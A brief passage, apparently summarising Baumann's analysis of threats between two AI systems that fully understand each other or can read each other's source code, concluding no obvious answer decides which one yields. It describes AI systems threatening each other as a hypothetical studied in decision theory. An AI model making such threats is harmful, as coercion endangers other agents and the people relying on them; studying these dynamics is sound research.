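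Two AIs that understood each other completely couldn't protect themselves by ignoring each other. The target would still wish that the threatener had never thought of it, so the two could agree on which was making the threat. That agreement wouldn't determine which of them gave way, and Baumann finds no obvious answer even when both can read each other's source code.
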